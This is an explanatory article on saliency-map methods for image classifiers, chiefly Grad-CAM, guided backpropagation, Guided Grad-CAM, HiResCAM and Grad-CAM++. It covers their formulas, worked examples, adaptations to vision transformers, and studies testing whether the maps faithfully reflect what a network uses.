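The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a grid of 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide. The smooth edges of the coloured patch come from enlarging this coarse grid to the size of the photograph, not from finer detail in the layer. Each cell also draws on an area of the photograph much larger than its own square, so the border of a red patch is only a rough guide to which pixels mattered.

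When Selvaraju and colleagues used the heatmaps as starting points for outlining objects, the method missed some bicycles, and they suspected that the frames were too thin for the grid. In another photograph, it outlined only people's faces. That may be correct, because the network may recognise people mostly by their faces, and a heatmap marks the parts that support the class, which need not cover the whole object. To recover fine detail, the researchers multiplied the heatmap by a guided backpropagation map.

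An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but its filters respond to simpler patterns that many classes share. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between class-specific patterns and spatial detail. When they moved to earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, the heatmaps for "tiger cat" got steadily worse. In a 200-layer ResNet, the heatmaps changed little between most neighbouring layers but sharply wherever the grid changed size. Those from the early groups of layers no longer highlighted the right animal.

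The last convolutional layer is still the usual choice in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook. Some later methods combine several layers. LayerCAM weights each cell separately and merges maps from different depths, as *Region-CAM* (2025) explains. Selvaraju and colleagues compared layers mainly by looking at the heatmaps. A poor heatmap at an early layer may accurately show what that layer contributes, so it is risky to judge the network by the layer with the best-looking map, even though that map is good for finding the object.

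### What the final ReLU removes

Where the weighted sum is negative, the features present count against the chosen class. Selvaraju and colleagues discard these negative values because they want only support for the class, and because those cells probably belong to other objects. In the worked example, the −0.5 in the sum for "cat" is in the cell that contains the dog.

They tested the choice by measuring localisation error on VGG-16, which was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. (The first figure is higher than the 56.51% above because they used one crop of each image here instead of ten.) They also tried ignoring the sign of each gradient, which lowered the error slightly to 58.19% but made the maps look worse. They point out that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the error hardly measures whether a heatmap can tell two classes apart.

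Grad-CAM gets its gradients from ordinary backpropagation and, unlike the guided rule, keeps negative signals until the very end. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the guided rule in the backward pass instead, the error fell very slightly, to 59.14%, but the maps became less class-discriminative. The deconvnet's rule raised the error to 83.95%.

The negative evidence is still present at that point, so it is easy to display. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients and run the same steps, which marks the regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. In the example, the reversed weights for "cat" are −0.5 and 0.25, and the heatmap becomes [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]]. This map marks the dog, and covering the dog should raise the "cat" score.

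### Finding a bias with heatmaps

A coarse patch can be enough to show which part of a scene a network relies on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on other search results but got only 82% right on the test images. The heatmaps mostly covered faces and hair, and the network was labelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

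The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images in each class the same. The retrained network got 90% right, and in the published examples its heatmaps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves instead. A red patch over a face doesn't show whether the network used gender, age or something else, so the researchers needed the network's mistakes and the count of training images to identify gender as the cause. The heatmaps helped them decide what to check, but a careful researcher might have counted the men and women anyway, and nobody compared the two approaches.

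### How averaging misleads

Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for the whole image. This is harmless if the later layers treat every position alike, as they do in a network that averages its feature maps. If they treat positions differently, the single weight can make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong part of the image.

Take one feature map with equally strong responses in two corners, and suppose that the class score depends only on the top-left cell:

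feature map = [[4, 0], [0, 4]]

gradient = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

The average gradient is 1/4. Multiplying the feature map by 1/4 gives [[1, 0], [0, 1]], so Grad-CAM marks both corners equally. But changing the bottom-right response from 4 to 0 would not change the score. Multiplying the feature map by the gradient cell by cell gives [[4, 0], [0, 0]], which marks only the top-left corner, the one that affects the score.

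Draelos and Carin proposed this cell-by-cell multiplication under the name HiResCAM:

heatmap = ReLU(sum over k of ∂S/∂Aₖ × Aₖ, cell by cell)

One criticism of Grad-CAM is that averaging the gradients loses their sign and scale. Because each feature map gets a single weight, its contribution to the heatmap has the same pattern as the map itself, or the reverse if the weight is negative. Multiplying the map by the gradient at each cell could strengthen one cell and reverse another, but multiplying by the average can't do both.

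Draelos and Carin prove that, for a network that ends in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer shows exactly how much each location contributes to the score. The score of such a network is a constant plus the sum, over all cells of all feature maps, of the cell's response times the classifier's weight for that cell. The gradient at each cell is that weight, so response times gradient is the cell's contribution. The guarantee does not hold at earlier layers or for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. In those cases, a gradient only predicts the effect of small changes.

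If a network averages its last feature maps, as an ordinary ResNet does, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM all give the same heatmap at that layer. Draelos and Carin therefore had to modify a ResNet and a DenseNet to remove the averaging before they could compare HiResCAM with Grad-CAM.

Forty-two crowd workers compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps from the modified ResNet without being told which method had made which. For most of the 20 kinds of object, they more often judged the Grad-CAM heatmap to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, for example, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, scoring 31.8 against HiResCAM's 29.1.

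Grad-CAM's maps looked better and scored better on localisation than HiResCAM's, even though Grad-CAM departs from the network's calculation. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object should never count as evidence that an explanation is correct, since a network may rely on the background, as in the husky example. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM suggests that the network recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM shows that it also used other parts of the picture.

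The difference could matter in medicine. Draelos and Carin show chest scans where Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) also gives the averaging step as the reason Grad-CAM sometimes highlights the wrong places in such scans. A doctor who saw the Grad-CAM heatmaps might reject a sound model or look for a fault it doesn't have.

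### Heat where the network cannot look

It is easier to show that a heatmap is wrong if the network is certain to ignore part of the image. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built such a network from VGG-16. They removed the last max-pooling step, which left a 14 × 14 grid, and permanently set to zero all the weights from the bottom nine rows of the grid to the first fully connected layer. Cells in the upper rows still draw on some pixels lower down, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, can't affect the output at all. The network still worked fairly well after training, with 66.5% of its top answers correct, against 71.5% for an unmasked version.

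Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 images. Each image showed two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part and one below it in the blind zone. They made one set by joining pieces of real photographs and the other with an image generator. A correct heatmap would leave the animal in the blind zone blank. They measured the heat in the blind zone as a percentage of the heat in the whole map, calculating each as the square root of the sum of the squared heatmap values.

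| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Score-CAM sets its weights without gradients, by measuring how the score changes when only the area marked by each feature map is visible. Like Grad-CAM, it gives each map a single weight, and it also fails in this case.

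A heatmap spread evenly over the whole image would score about 49% on this measure, the square root of 0.24. Grad-CAM scores well below that, so it mostly highlights the part of the image the network can use. But the correct score is zero, and a user who saw a warm patch on the lower animal would naturally conclude that the network had used it.

HiResCAM gets a perfect score, but it gives no heat to any cell in the nine disconnected rows, which leaves 61% of the image blank when the map is enlarged. Only 24% of the image is unable to affect the network's output. The other 37% can still affect it through the cells above those rows. HiResCAM correctly shows which cells of the last layer the network uses, but enlarging the grid treats each cell as if it depended only on the pixels it covers.

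Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simple untrained network whose lower half is disconnected. With more than 20 filters, the average Grad-CAM heat over many random networks is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the disconnected half. Much of this comes from the final ReLU. With random weights, the sum in a cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average must be positive. The theorem shows that the formula doesn't prevent heat from appearing in unused regions, but the experiment with the trained network is much better evidence that this happens in practice.

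### Grad-CAM++

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different problem. It reports that Grad-CAM often misses some of the objects when a photograph contains several of the same class, and often marks only part of a single object. The paper explains this with three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which 15, 4 and 2 cells are active. If the gradient is 1 in each active cell and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The map with two active cells almost disappears from the heatmap, even though each of those cells matters as much as any active cell in the other maps.

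Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. In the form that most programs use, the coefficient for each cell is

1 / (2 + (sum of all responses in the map) × (gradient at the cell))

For the three maps above, this gives total weights of 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5. The small maps now count for much more.

In real networks, though, the correction has little effect. Lerma and Lucas measured the second term in the denominator on VGG-16 and found that it is usually tiny compared with 2. For one sample image it mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.15, giving coefficients between 0.48 and 0.53, and results were similar across 10,000 photographs. A coefficient that is always about one half has no effect after scaling, which leaves Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed before averaging. In their example the two heatmaps are nearly identical.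 The formula is also unstable, because the denominator can come close to zero. In rare cases the coefficient passed 500,000, and one fell below −1,000,000.

Removing negative gradients before averaging can make the map highlight the wrong object. Suppose the gradients for the class "cat" over the four cells of the dog map are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Their average is −0.25, as in the worked example, and the dog gets no heat. If the negative gradients are first set to zero, the average becomes 0.125 and the dog gets some heat in the "cat" map.

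In the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Grad-CAM++ put more heat in the blind zone than Grad-CAM did. In a small test on 200 images of hand signs, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) found that Grad-CAM++ maps were sharper but less faithful than Grad-CAM maps. Neither result shows which method is better in general. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), found that the ranking of CAM methods by faithfulness varied across networks and settings.

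### Adapting Grad-CAM to vision transformers

Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps, but researchers often apply Grad-CAM to them. A transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers called a token. The standard design adds a class token, which collects information from the patches through attention and serves as the input to the final classifier.

The most direct adaptation treats each position in these lists as a feature map. A network with 16-pixel patches turns a 224 × 224 photograph into 196 patch tokens, which form a 14 × 14 grid. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) does this with the patch tokens from the transformer's last block. It averages the gradients over the patches, forms the weighted sum, applies the ReLU and rearranges the result into a grid.

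It is easier to choose the wrong layer in a vision transformer than in a CNN. After the last attention step, patches can no longer pass information to the class token. If the classifier uses only that token, the class score doesn't depend on the patch tokens at the end of the last block, so their gradients are zero and the heatmap is blank. The method used for the X-rays can therefore work only if the classifier also uses the patch tokens, for example by averaging them. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) found nearly blank maps in the final layer of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps.

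A researcher also has to decide which numbers inside a block to use, and whether the weights should come from the gradients of the patches or of the class token. Some adaptations use the attention weights instead of the tokens and multiply them by their gradients without averaging over the image, so they differ considerably from the original formula. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible heatmaps that these choices allow for one photograph and one class. In their example photograph of a terrier, some maps concentrate on the dog, while others mark the surroundings or look almost like its negative.

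Few researchers who apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers say which version they used. Wall and colleagues searched major computer vision and machine learning outlets in April 2026 and found 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer. Only 26 justified the adaptation or cited earlier work they followed, and those 26 used 13 distinct methods. Another 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or similar methods for CNNs.

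About 77% of the 175 papers used the heatmaps only as illustrations. Even this use carries a risk, because with so many versions available, a researcher can pick the one that falls most neatly on the object, perhaps without noticing that this is a choice. Wall and colleagues ask researchers to report the layer, the numbers they took from it, the source of the gradients and how they combined them, so that others can at least reproduce the picture. They don't claim that any version is the correct one.

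## The two maps side by side, and the map that multiplies them

### One photograph, two classes

The opening figure of the Grad-CAM paper compares the two methods on a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, with one row of maps for the class "tiger cat" and another for "boxer". Both rows use the same photograph and the same network, VGG-16, so any difference between a method's two maps comes from the class.

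The two guided backpropagation maps are nearly the same. Both show the cat and the dog in fine detail, and Selvaraju and colleagues call them "indistinguishable" in a shorter paper. We would expect this, because guided backpropagation discards the negative signals that could have cancelled the other animal's edges. In the Grad-CAM heatmaps, the red patch covers the cat in one row and the dog in the other, but it is too coarse to show stripes or ears.

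The figure also includes maps from an occlusion test, which Selvaraju and colleagues describe as very similar to the Grad-CAM heatmaps. The colours are easy to misread because red marks support for the class in the heatmaps, while blue marks it in the occlusion maps. The match is encouraging, since the occlusion maps come from changing the image, but this is one photograph that the researchers picked to introduce their method.

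Someone who saw only the "tiger cat" row might well prefer the guided map, which shows a cat with clear stripes. Its weakness becomes obvious only when the same network and photograph produce almost the same map for "boxer". Generating a map for a second class takes seconds and is worth doing before interpreting a saliency map.

### The main differences

| | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
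| What the method differentiates | The class score with respect to the pixels, with an altered rule at each ReLU | The class score with respect to a late layer's feature maps, by ordinary backpropagation |
| Resolution | One value per pixel and colour | One value per grid cell, enlarged to the size of the photograph |
| Dependence on class | Very little | Strong |
| What the eye sees | A line drawing of most objects in the picture | A soft patch over one region |
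| Usual display | A grey relief, without the photograph | A coloured heatmap over the photograph |
| Typical misreading | "The network chose this class because of these details" | "The network used everything under the red and nothing else" |

A grey relief shows zero as mid-grey, positive values as lighter pixels and negative values as darker ones. Negative values can appear even though the guided rule blocks negative signals at every ReLU, because the first layer's filters contain negative weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, display maps either with the signs removed or with different colours for positive and negative values. The same map can look quite different in the two versions.

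A heatmap laid over a photograph also shows the photograph's detail. A viewer sees whiskers under the red patch, but Grad-CAM didn't pick them out. These differences in display may affect how well people do with the maps, apart from what the maps contain.

Guided maps are easy to misread. Adebayo and colleagues compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to that output. The researchers warn of confirmation bias, because edges often fall on the object the network named, and a person who already knows the answer may mistake them for the reason the network gave it. For example, an outlined ear looks like evidence for a boxer if the label is "boxer".

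People tend to take the edge of a Grad-CAM patch too literally. The map can highlight regions that the network didn't use, as the blind-zone experiment showed. It can also leave out regions that mattered, because the final ReLU removes evidence against the class and the coarse grid can miss small or thin objects.

Selvaraju and colleagues may make this mistake themselves. They asked a question-answering model what a person in a photograph was hitting, and it answered "tennis ball". They concluded from the maps that the model had relied on the context, not the ball. That is quite possible, since a tennis player usually hits a tennis ball. But a ball is small compared with a grid cell, so its absence from the map is weak evidence that the model ignored it. Covering the ball and asking again would be a much better test.

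### Multiplying the maps

To get both fine detail and dependence on the class, Selvaraju and colleagues combined the two methods into a third map, Guided Grad-CAM. They compute both maps for the same class, enlarge the heatmap to the size of the photograph and multiply the two maps pixel by pixel:

Guided Grad-CAM = enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap × guided backpropagation map

The guided map has three values at each pixel, one per colour, and the heatmap's single value multiplies all three. The procedure needs one forward pass and two backward passes. The ordinary backward pass stops at the late layer, and the guided one continues to the pixels.

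The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* describes the heatmap as a filter on the guided map. Some made-up values for the cat and dog show how this works. To keep the example simple, the guided map is exactly the same for both classes.

| Part of the photograph | Guided map | Heat for "tiger cat" | Product for "tiger cat" | Heat for "boxer" | Product for "boxer" |
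|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's stripes | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Cat's plain chest | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Dog's ear | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

A pixel stays bright only if both maps are high there. For "tiger cat", the stripes stay bright. The cat's chest dims because it has few edges, and the dog's ear dims because it has little heat. Adding the maps would work much less well because the ear would score 1.0 against 1.8 for the stripes, so the dog would remain clearly visible.

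In the paper's figure, the product for "tiger cat" keeps the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes, while the boxer disappears. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the deconvnet in place of guided backpropagation and got similar results, but the deconvnet's maps contained artefacts and were generally noisier.

The method also worked on photographs sampled at random from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that usually contain several objects. Selvaraju and colleagues report that the map for "toilet seat" marked only the seat, although there was also a dog in the picture, and that the map for "torch" marked a tiny torch in an odd position. Random sampling makes these examples more convincing than the cat and dog example, though the researchers still judged them by eye.

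### What the product inherits

The product gets almost all of its dependence on the class from the heatmap and almost all of its fine detail from the guided map. This matters because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted the detail, such as the stripes, to help explain why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

The stripes may well be important to the network, but the product can't show that they are. They also appear in the guided map for "boxer", a class they can hardly support. They appear in the "tiger cat" product because they are edges in a region where the heatmap is warm, and they would still appear there if the network had recognised the cat by the shape of its face.

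Comparing "tiger cat" with another breed of cat would be more informative. The heatmaps for both breeds would probably cover much the same area of the animal, and the guided maps would be nearly identical, so their products would look alike. Guided Grad-CAM can separate a cat from a dog beside it, but it is poorly suited to explaining a choice between two labels for the same animal.

Other researchers have made the same criticism. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, and neither did guided backpropagation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls both methods essentially edge detectors. That is fair for the lines in a Guided Grad-CAM map, but it goes too far for the map as a whole, because the lines move from the cat to the dog when the class changes, which an edge detector can't do. *Revisiting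 Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the random-weights test and reports that guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on modified versions of it.

Multiplication can also hide a fault that Grad-CAM would have revealed. Take the classifier that labels a husky "wolf" because of the snow. Suppose the heatmap gives the snow a value of 1.0 and the dog's muzzle 0.1. Smooth snow has almost no edges, so the guided map might give it 0.02 and the muzzle 0.8. The products are 0.02 for the snow and 0.08 for the muzzle, which makes the muzzle four times as bright even though the heatmap gave the snow ten times the muzzle's value. After scaling, a developer would see a neat drawing of a dog's face and might conclude that the network was working properly. Sky, water and bare skin have the same problem, so it is safer to look at the plain heatmap as well.

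The product also inherits Grad-CAM's location errors, except at pixels with no connection to the class score, where guided backpropagation is exactly zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a network with a blind zone, and the product would be blank across that zone even where Grad-CAM highlighted it. But most misplaced highlights fall on regions with some connection to the score, and there the product can make the error more persuasive. If the heatmap for a lung abnormality wrongly covers the heart, multiplying it by a guided map may turn a vague patch into a sharp picture of the heart.

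The opposite error is also possible. The product is zero wherever the heatmap is zero, however strong the guided map is there. If the heatmap doesn't cover a bicycle's thin frame, the frame will be missing from the product too, even if the guided map shows it clearly.

Even when the heatmap is correct, the product's values have no clear meaning. Guided backpropagation values, unlike plain gradients, don't predict how the score will respond to a small change in a pixel, and multiplying them by heat values between 0 and 1 doesn't change that. A bright pixel in a Guided Grad-CAM map is best read as an edge in a region that Grad-CAM marked.

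The product can still be useful when read in that limited way. Selvaraju and colleagues used it to study photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified, making one map for the network's answer and another for the correct class. For a photograph of a volcano that the network labelled "sandbar", the "sandbar" map marked the foreground and the "volcano" map marked the volcano. This suggests that the photograph supported both labels and that the mistake was partly about which object to name.

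In another case the network predicted "syringes", and the researchers argue that people would struggle to see why without the map. They conclude that seemingly unreasonable predictions can have reasonable explanations. The map does suggest where to look, but someone who has just read "syringes" is likely to find something thin and straight in a detailed drawing, so the resemblance could come partly from the viewer.

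### Captions and boxes

The clearest numerical advantage for the product in the Grad-CAM paper comes from image captioning. An early version of the paper made this comparison only by eye, and the version for the 2017 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) added measurements. The researchers studied a model that writes one caption for a whole photograph and had not been trained to locate anything in it.

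To get captions with known locations, they used a second model, DenseCap, which draws boxes on a photograph and writes a caption for each box. They generated five captions per photograph, computed the log probability that the first model gave to each one, and made saliency maps from the gradient of that log probability. A map that highlights the right place should be brighter inside the caption's box than outside it, so they divided the average intensity inside by the average intensity outside.

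| Map | Intensity inside the box ÷ intensity outside |
|---|---|
| Uniform map | 1.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.32 ± 0.08 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.27 ± 0.18 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 6.38 ± 0.99 |

Selvaraju and colleagues take this as evidence that Grad-CAM can locate what a caption describes, even in a model trained without bounding boxes. The numbers support that claim, and the multiplied map's lead is much larger than the margins of error. But the ratio measures only location, not how faithful a map is to the model.

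The boxes come from DenseCap, a different model from the captioning model under study. They show where the described object is, but the captioning model may have relied on the background, as the husky classifier did. If that captioning model gives "a man on a surfboard" a high probability mostly because of the waves, a faithful map will get a low ratio.

The ratio for guided backpropagation is well above 1, even though Selvaraju and colleagues say that its maps do not change noticeably between different predictions of the captioning model. This is probably because DenseCap draws its boxes around objects, which tend to have more edges than the background. A plain edge detector would probably score above 1 too, without using the captioning model at all.

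Much of the product map's lead comes from the multiplication itself. If the bright spots of the two maps were unrelated within the box and within the background, the product map's ratio would equal their two ratios multiplied together, 2.32 × 3.27, or about 7.6. The measured ratio is 6.38. The comparison is rough because the published figures summarise many photographs, but it shows that the high ratio needn't reflect any new information about the model.

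Squaring a heatmap has a similar effect. If a heatmap has a value of 3.27 everywhere inside the box and 1 everywhere outside, squaring every value raises the ratio from 3.27 to about 10.7. That is well above the score for Guided Grad-CAM, although the squared map contains the same information as the original. The ratio increases with the contrast between the inside and outside of the box. To test faithfulness, the researchers would have had to cover the highlighted regions and measure how far the probability of the caption fell.

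## Tests of whether each map reflects the model

### Covering parts of the image

A faithful map should give high values to the parts of an image that the class score depends on. Selvaraju and colleagues checked this by computing the rank correlation between each saliency map and an occlusion map. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. It is 1 if both maps rank all locations in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

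They averaged the results over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday scenes labelled with 20 kinds of object.

| Map | Rank correlation with the occlusion map |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.220 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |

Contrastive excitation backpropagation sends a signal back through positive weights only, then subtracts the map for "anything but this class".

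Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. It does correlate better with the occlusion map than those methods do, but all the correlations are low. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.254 means that Grad-CAM and the occlusion map agree about 59% of the time on which of two randomly chosen locations in a photograph matters more. Guided backpropagation agrees with the occlusion map about 56% of the time, and guessing would agree 50% of the time.

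Some of this disagreement doesn't reflect errors in the saliency maps. Large parts of most photographs hardly affect the score, so their order in the occlusion map is mostly accidental. Grad-CAM's final ReLU also sets many locations to exactly zero, which leaves them tied. The occlusion map is an imperfect standard too, since it changes with the colour and size of the patch. Comparing correlations between methods is therefore more informative than looking at any one correlation alone.

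That comparison may still favour coarse maps. For their published occlusion pictures, Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35. A square that size covers an edge together with everything around it, so neighbouring pixels get nearly the same occlusion value. Take a row of eight pixels in which the first four belong to the object:

occlusion map = [8, 8, 8, 8, 1, 1, 1, 1]

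soft patch = [5, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0]

outline = [9, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0]

The soft patch's rank correlation with the occlusion map is 1, and the outline's is 0.58, although both highlight only the object. Blurring the outline before the comparison would remove the difference.

Resolution can't explain the whole result, though. Guided Grad-CAM is as detailed as guided backpropagation and has the highest correlation in the table. CAM is as coarse as Grad-CAM and does clearly worse, although it needed a retrained network. Whether a map highlights the right object probably matters more than how blurry it is.

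The 2017 conference version of the paper repeated the test on a model that answers questions about images. The correlation was 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for guided backpropagation, each with a margin of 0.038. By the same conversion, the maps agreed with occlusion on about 71% and 64% of pairs. It is hard to say why agreement was so much better than in the earlier test, because the model and the images were both different. Grad-CAM scored higher in both tests, which makes the ranking more believable.

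Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with records of where people looked when they answered questions about images. The correlation was 0.136 over 1,374 question-image pairs, so the heatmaps tended slightly to cover the places people looked at. This comparison doesn't test faithfulness, because a model may get its answer from somewhere else.

### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers, rather than changing the image as occlusion does. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains what the network learned should change when they are replaced.

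The main test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomises the weights of Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, from the class scores downwards. It first replaces the top layer's weights with random ones and makes a new map. It then randomises the next block as well, and so on through 17 stages until no learned weights are left. Another version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in the others.

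They used four measures of how similar each new map was to the original. Two were rank correlations, one using the signed values and one using their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness and contrast within small windows. The fourth compares the directions of edges in each part of the two maps.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomized, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same on every network tested, whichever layers were random. In an example from a competition to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues made one guided map with a trained network and another with a completely random one. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have told from the second map that the network was untrained.

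They also shuffled the training labels randomly, trained a network on them until it got more than 95% of the training images right, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A network trained this way has memorised its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. Its Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected pieces. The guided maps changed too, but on a handwritten zero, the guided map still gave positive values to most of the digit, and someone who saw only that map would probably have found it convincing.

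Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass these checks, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. One of their own measures doesn't fit this verdict. On SSIM, Grad-CAM stayed near the top along with the two methods that failed. The formula suggests why. For the same small window in maps A and B,

SSIM = (2·mA·mB + c1) / (mA² + mB² + c1) × (2·cov + c2) / (vA + vB + c2)

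where m is the average value in the window, v is the variance, cov is the covariance between the maps, and c1 and c2 are small constants. Adebayo and colleagues used windows 5 pixels wide. A heatmap enlarged from a coarse grid is almost flat across 5 pixels, so both variances and the covariance are close to zero and the second fraction is close to 1. Where both heatmaps are blank, the first fraction is 1 as well. Two heatmaps can therefore get a high SSIM even if the red patch has moved. Grad-CAM's pass has to rest on the other measures and on looking at the maps.

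Guided Grad-CAM fails even though Grad-CAM, one of its two components, passes. This is probably because ImageNet photographs mostly show one large object. The Grad-CAM heatmap can change shape considerably and still cover much of that object, and wherever it does, the same lines from guided backpropagation remain visible.

### Why the top layers matter so little

Nie and colleagues had earlier proved that guided backpropagation roughly copies the image when the weights are random. Sixt and colleagues offer a different explanation for why many methods with altered backward rules ignore the later layers. They proved that, under certain conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries converges to a rank-1 matrix, which maps every starting signal to the same direction.

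For example, suppose that each step of the backward pass multiplies the signal by the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Class A starts with the signal (1, 0) and class B with (0, 1).

| Steps back | Signal for A | Signal for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |
| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) |

The two signals start out unrelated, but after four steps and the usual scaling they are indistinguishable. Randomizing the weights in the top layers would change only the starting signal, so it would hardly affect the map either.

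Guided backpropagation doesn't quite meet the conditions of the proof, because it multiplies by the network's ordinary weights, many of which are negative, and removes negative signals afterwards. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) makes this point and proposes an explanation that does cover guided backpropagation, based on how closely the map aligns with the input. Under this explanation, the map changes if random weights destroy the alignment that builds up from layer to layer. This fits the experiments by Nie and colleagues, in which randomizing early layers visibly changed the guided map and randomizing late layers didn't.

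### Is the randomisation test fair?

Several researchers have argued that Adebayo and colleagues' test is less decisive than it looks. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld object to the choice of images. If a photograph contains one object in the middle, a trained network and even a random one may respond mostly to that object. The correct maps for the two networks would then be similar, so their similarity would not be evidence for or against the method.

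They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore something that a random network would respond to. In one task, each image joined two small photographs from different groups of classes, such as an espresso from the first group and a baboon from the second. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group. They trained a ResNet on these pairs until it labelled about 77% of the test images correctly. The guided maps for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while those for a random network highlighted both halves. Plain gradient maps showed the same difference. In another task, one network learned to name a handwritten digit and a second learned to name a shape added beside it. In the examples shown, each network's guided map highlighted the object that network had learned to name.

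These results fit poorly with the view that guided backpropagation is only an edge detector, since an edge detector would outline the baboon too. They fit better with the finding by Nie and colleagues that trained convolutional layers filter out part of the photograph. But the tasks were unusual because the network never had to recognise the baboon, so its filters could stop responding to it. An ordinary ImageNet network has to recognise both boxers and tiger cats, and its guided maps show both animals whichever class we ask about. A guided map may therefore show what a network has learned to ignore altogether without showing what supports a particular class. Yona and Greenfeld showed example maps instead of similarity scores, and they did not test Grad-CAM.

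Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed a conflict between two kinds of test. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 regions that each map rated highest, one by one, with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and two methods derived from it, judging by how the network's output fell. Yet the plain gradient does much better on the randomisation test.

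Their explanation starts with a hypothetical method that ignores the network and returns different random speckle each time. The covariance between two such maps is about zero, so the second fraction in the SSIM formula shrinks to c2 / (vA + vB + c2), which is tiny, and the method would get nearly the best possible score on the test despite being useless. Plain gradient maps are noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may just be speckle. This objection matters less for Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are smooth.

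Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are random. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, so the lake should stay blank in both maps. Strong responses also tend to survive. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and one group's responses are at least ten times as strong as the other's. By their theorem, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is about 3%. In a ResNet, shortcuts carry signals past each layer, so the class scores may stay strongly correlated with the original ones when a single layer is randomised. A map that changed completely in that case would be wrong.

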